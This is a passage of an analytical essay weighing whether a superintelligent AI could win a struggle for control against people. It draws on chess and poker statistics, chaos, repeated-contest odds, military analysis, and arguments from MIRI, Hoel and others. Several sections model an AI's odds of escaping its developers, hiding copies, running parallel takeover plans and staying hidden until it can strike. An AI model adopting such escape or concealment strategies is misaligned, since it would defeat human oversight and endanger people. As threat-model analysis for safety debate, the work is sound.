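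Pinball is chaotic, so small errors in measuring the ball's position grow quickly, by about fivefold with each bounce according to an estimate in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. A player who could measure the ball a million times more precisely would therefore predict only eight or nine more bounces. Weather is also chaotic, and Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, the best simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

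Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder to manipulate a person by simulating them, though they say nobody yet knows how far chaos in single neurons affects the brain as a whole. Persuasion may not need such detail, since the AI systems that outdid elite debaters changed people's opinions without simulating anyone's neurons.

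Real tasks are probably most like tic-tac-toe when the weaker side has a simple move that works whatever the opponent does. A guard ordered never to open a certain door, for example, can keep it shut unless someone persuades the guard to open it.

A skill ceiling is hard to recognise from below. According to *The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, the Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge and surpassed every human level of play in three days, though the best human players might have seemed close to the ceiling. A machine can also stop improving before it reaches the ceiling. At queen odds, Leela eventually stopped improving when it searched more positions, which looked like a ceiling until Joshi changed the search method. A proof, such as the one for tic-tac-toe, is better evidence of a ceiling. Without a proof, the next best evidence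 is that several very different methods all stop improving at the same level.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that skill has a lower ceiling for long-term goals than for short-term ones, because detailed prediction soon becomes impossible and everyone must rely on rules of thumb. According to AI Impacts, their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country.

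The Swedish data support this only weakly, since they show who gets these jobs rather than who does them well. AI Impacts points out that chief executives may also need charisma, and that good rules of thumb are hard to find. It thinks the argument gives a reason to expect a smaller advantage from intelligence, but not one close to zero.

The usual reply to arguments from chaos is that an agent doesn't have to predict what it can control. Good pinball players keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. A double pendulum moves chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos, if it worked, would also prove that people can't plan, so its defenders must show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world.

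This reply seems right about prediction, but control usually takes resources. Anyone who wanted to steer the weather would need aircraft to seed clouds and would have to adjust the plan every day. A smart agent can often get around a limit on prediction by using more force, but that doesn't help much if it lacks force.

### How luck shrinks a lead

Suppose a coin toss settles 80% of contests, and the better side wins 99% of the rest. Its overall chance of winning a contest is then

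0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 99% = 59.8%

A 99% chance corresponds to a lead of roughly 800 Elo points, while 59.8% corresponds to 69. More skill would barely help. A perfect player, who never loses when the coin isn't involved, would win 60% of the time. Luck therefore creates a skill ceiling of its own:

| Share settled by coin toss | Perfect player's chance in one contest | Equivalent Elo lead | Contests needed for a 95% chance of winning most of them |
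|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 | 1 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 | 9 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 | about 65 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 | about 1,080 |

A rating system fitted to the contest with a lot of luck would correctly put the two sides 69 points apart. The mistake is to measure a gap in a game with little luck, such as chess, and expect the same gap in a struggle with much more.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, replaced half of more than four million real chess results with coin flips and recalculated the ratings. Among players with at least 100 games, the standard deviation of ratings fell from 188 to 56. Averaging the chances, as in the formula above, predicts a fall to only about 88. The rest of the drop probably comes from the rating method, which starts everyone at zero and adjusts ratings more cautiously when results are noisy. The measured spread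 therefore somewhat understates how much skill is left.

By the same measure, two-player online poker has about as much skill as chess with three out of four results replaced by coin flips. A regular poker player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent wins 54.4% of their matches and needs 59 matches for a 75% chance of being ahead. The published version of the study, Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), puts the number at about a hundred games.

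Yet some people make a living from poker. Duersch and colleagues explain that professionals play many matches at once and look for weak opponents. The average rating gap between two poker opponents was five times the standard deviation of all players' ratings, compared with at most about two and a half times in the other games. A lot of luck is not a great obstacle for a skilled player who can choose whom to play and how often.

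### One contest or many?

If the better side has a 59.8% chance of winning each contest, it has about a 98% chance of winning most of 101 independent contests. The argument from luck therefore depends partly on whether a struggle for control is more like one contest or 101.

A struggle between people and an AI might consist of thousands of small contests over computer accounts, money, employees and public opinion. It might also depend on one or two events that cannot be repeated, such as whether an engineer notices a strange file transfer on a particular night.

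Even when there are many contests, a single chance event may affect all of them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one event, such as a sudden ban on large data centres, decides all 101 contests, and that it is equally likely to favour either side. Otherwise, the contests are decided independently. This possibility lowers the better side's overall chance of winning from 98% to 79%.

As with battlefields, the better side's odds depend on how many contests it has to win. Out of five, it has a 68% chance of winning most, a 99% chance of winning at least one and an 8% chance of winning them all. An AI that can survive four failed escape attempts is therefore much more likely to escape than one whose developers will delete it after the first failure they notice.

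MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many approaches and try them simultaneously, since only one has to work. If ten independent plans each have a 20% chance, at least one succeeds 89% of the time, and trying them together leaves people no time to learn from the failures. But if all ten also depend on the same hidden copy of the AI, and people have a 50% chance of finding it first, the chance of success falls to about 45%. Adding more plans that depend on that copy can never raise it above 50%.

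A poor side may also go broke before its luck evens out. In the next example, the two sides have ten units of resources between them. The loser of each contest gives the winner one unit, and they continue until one side has nothing:

| Better side's starting units | Its chance of taking everything | Chance if the sides were equally skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 71% | 30% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% |

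If each contest were for half a unit, the side that starts with one unit would win everything 55% of the time instead of 33%. A clever but poor agent should therefore play many contests for low stakes, while its richer opponent should try to force a single contest for high stakes.

Repetition helps the stronger side less when it has many rivals. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) models sports leagues in which the weaker team always has the same chance of an upset. When that chance is 44%, as in baseball, the best team finishes a 162-game season with the best record only 31% of the time. Against a single opponent, a team that wins 56% of its games would win most of 163 games about 94% of the time. In the league, it has to finish ahead of every other team, including a second-best team that also has a 56% chance of winning each game against the rest.

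A struggle among several AI companies, governments and AI systems may be like a league, where the smartest contestant could be more likely to win than any other and still probably lose. That would not reassure people much if most of the other strong contestants were also AIs.

### Contests an agent can't decline

Poker professionals can leave a table when the opposition is too good, but an AI can't do without electricity, cooling and spare parts. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that few if any robots have the dexterity to mend power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A reader who quoted this passage expected robots to gain that dexterity soon. Until they do, an AI that wants to be rid of people has to keep them maintaining its machines. Once they do, it will still need factories and power stations that people now control.

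One forced contest can outweigh many that an agent has chosen well. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning each of ten contests it picks, but must also capture and hold a power station, which it has a 30% chance of doing. Its chance of winning all eleven is 27%. Becoming perfect at the first ten would raise that only to 30%.

Two sides may fight even when a deal would be better for both. If the AI would win a war 60% of the time, and the war would leave each side worse off by a tenth of what they are fighting over, both would prefer any division that gives the AI between 50% and 70%. But neither side may know the AI's real chances, and promises may not hold. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 95% next year, it can then demand at least 85%, whatever it has agreed to now. People who expect to be left with 15% or less would do better to fight at once, which is worth 30% to them on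 average, so the AI's growing strength would force it into an early contest.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose such a fight, because armies learn to be unpredictable. In 1940, Germany beat France by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but the Allies could have cut off the German army in the Ardennes if they had reacted sooner. A superhuman planner might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

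Playing unpredictably protects a weaker player, but it secures only what the position is worth, which may be very little. Someone who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors wins, draws and loses a third of the time each, no matter how skilled the opponent is. But a side outnumbered 5 to 1 in Colonel Blotto can expect to win at most 10% of the battlefields, however cleverly it randomises.

Weisiger's argument about prepared defences seems stronger. Modern firepower destroys troops that gather in one place, so defenders spread out under cover and give up ground slowly. A brilliant attacker could find the way through with the fewest losses, but they would still be heavy. Factories would also limit how quickly an army run by a fast AI could win, because it would need constant supplies of new equipment. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and any weapon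 that gives one side an advantage becomes the other's main target. Weisiger adds that defenders can use AI too, which may make well-supplied positions even harder to take.

He also mentions nuclear deterrence, computers with no network connection, and populations that resist a conqueror, as in Iraq and Afghanistan. The point about unconnected computers applies only to those that really are cut off.

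Weisiger writes about two states with armies and borders, only one of which has advanced AI. His analysis is good evidence that intelligence wouldn't make a frontal attack easy. It applies much less to an AI that already runs inside its opponent's companies and may not need to capture anything until people depend on it.

### Positions with no winning move

The writer Erik Hoel goes further in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines playing chess against a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns, and expects to win easily although he is no expert. This is very plausible, since titotal usually beat Stockfish when the engine was missing only its queen. A queen is worth 9 points by the usual values, and Hoel's opponent would be missing 31 points' worth of pieces.

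Hoel also thinks that great human players with a 30-second head start in the video game StarCraft would consistently beat a superintelligence, though he cites no test of this. He thinks taking over the world would be harder still, since a single agent would be like a StarCraft player with one worker on a map covered in enemy bases. In his view, people overrate intelligence because they usually judge it in games where everything else is equal.

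He compares the AI's position to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* designed to be impossible to win. In the films, Captain Kirk wins it by secretly reprogramming the simulator beforehand. Kirk's trick shows why people who agree about a position on the board can still disagree about the dispute, though it doesn't prove that every hopeless position has a way out.

Both sides can accept that some positions are hopeless and still disagree about whether an AI would start in one. Hoel's scenario assumes that the AI acts alone, with almost no resources, against a united humanity that knows it is an enemy. One reader replied that people may instead hand over control voluntarily, because AI makes better decisions. Another pointed out that Hoel's claim that nobody can consistently conquer the world depends heavily on the word "consistently". A 10% chance of success would be far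 from consistent, but most people would still find it alarming.

### Avoiding bad odds, and adding numbers

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think a superintelligence would recognise a hopeless fight and not start it. MIRI writes that such an adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and would stay hidden or make itself indispensable until it could strike decisively. If so, it would choose a time and method that made luck and prepared defences matter less.

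In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to build technology with so much margin for error that it works despite remaining uncertainties, as Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers already do this. Someone who builds a bridge ten times stronger than necessary doesn't need an exact wind forecast. But the extra strength takes extra steel, so here too an agent makes up for uncertainty with resources.

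Speed might supply those resources. MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thought and one year of physical tests, they would finish the thinking in about eight hours but still need a year for the tests, so the project would go about ten times faster.

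To do better, the scientists would have to get by with fewer tests. MIRI gives the example of space probe designers, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are so expensive. The example is awkward because Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes in their book to illustrate how hard it is to get something right the first time. Many of a probe's faults show up only after launch. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than human engineers, but new weapons or factories that it had hardly tested could also have faults that show up only in use.

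Another reply doesn't require AI to be smarter than people. Suppose it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train a human-level AI and 10^14 per second to run it. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they might have more force than their opponents by the time a contest over factories or territory became unavoidable. Hoel's example of a single StarCraft worker would not describe that contest.

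The figure of 300 million copies depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. AI Impacts cites an informal poll in which most experts thought simulating a human brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second. At 10^18, the same computers could run only about 30,000 copies. An AI doesn't have to simulate a brain, so it could need far less computation, but the 300 million is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

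The copies would also have to work together. Kraus objects that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to control those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus adds that the obstacles in the book's takeover story are also opportunities for defence, since better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would remove some of the steps the fictional AI relies on.

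### What counts as intelligence?

Part of this dispute is about what counts as intelligence. Hoel keeps resources and starting positions fixed and asks what better thinking would add. The superintelligence MIRI describes is also very fast and can copy itself. This report counts copies as force, because 300 million human-level workers are a large workforce rather than a clever one. Anyone whose argument relies on copies partly concedes Hoel's point that cleverness isn't enough, while still disagreeing with him about the danger.

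Some people define intelligence by its results. A reader replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes intelligence as the ability to push events in an intended direction, rather than to predict them. By that definition, an agent that rarely got its way wouldn't be very intelligent, so "a superintelligence might often lose" would be close to a contradiction. The claim is obviously true if intelligence means skill at prediction, as pinball shows.

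A single program with no money or allies that openly attacked the whole world on its first day would almost certainly lose, and MIRI's argument doesn't imply otherwise. Hoel's argument is about a "lone entity", so it doesn't rule out victory for hundreds of millions of programs that work together and already run much of the economy.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts: whether the first kind of agent could turn into the second before anyone stopped it, how many physical experiments it would need on the way, and how soon robots could keep a power grid running without people. The amount of luck in such a struggle is also a factual matter, but it is much harder to measure because nobody has a record of struggles for control comparable to the millions of chess games that Duersch and colleagues used.
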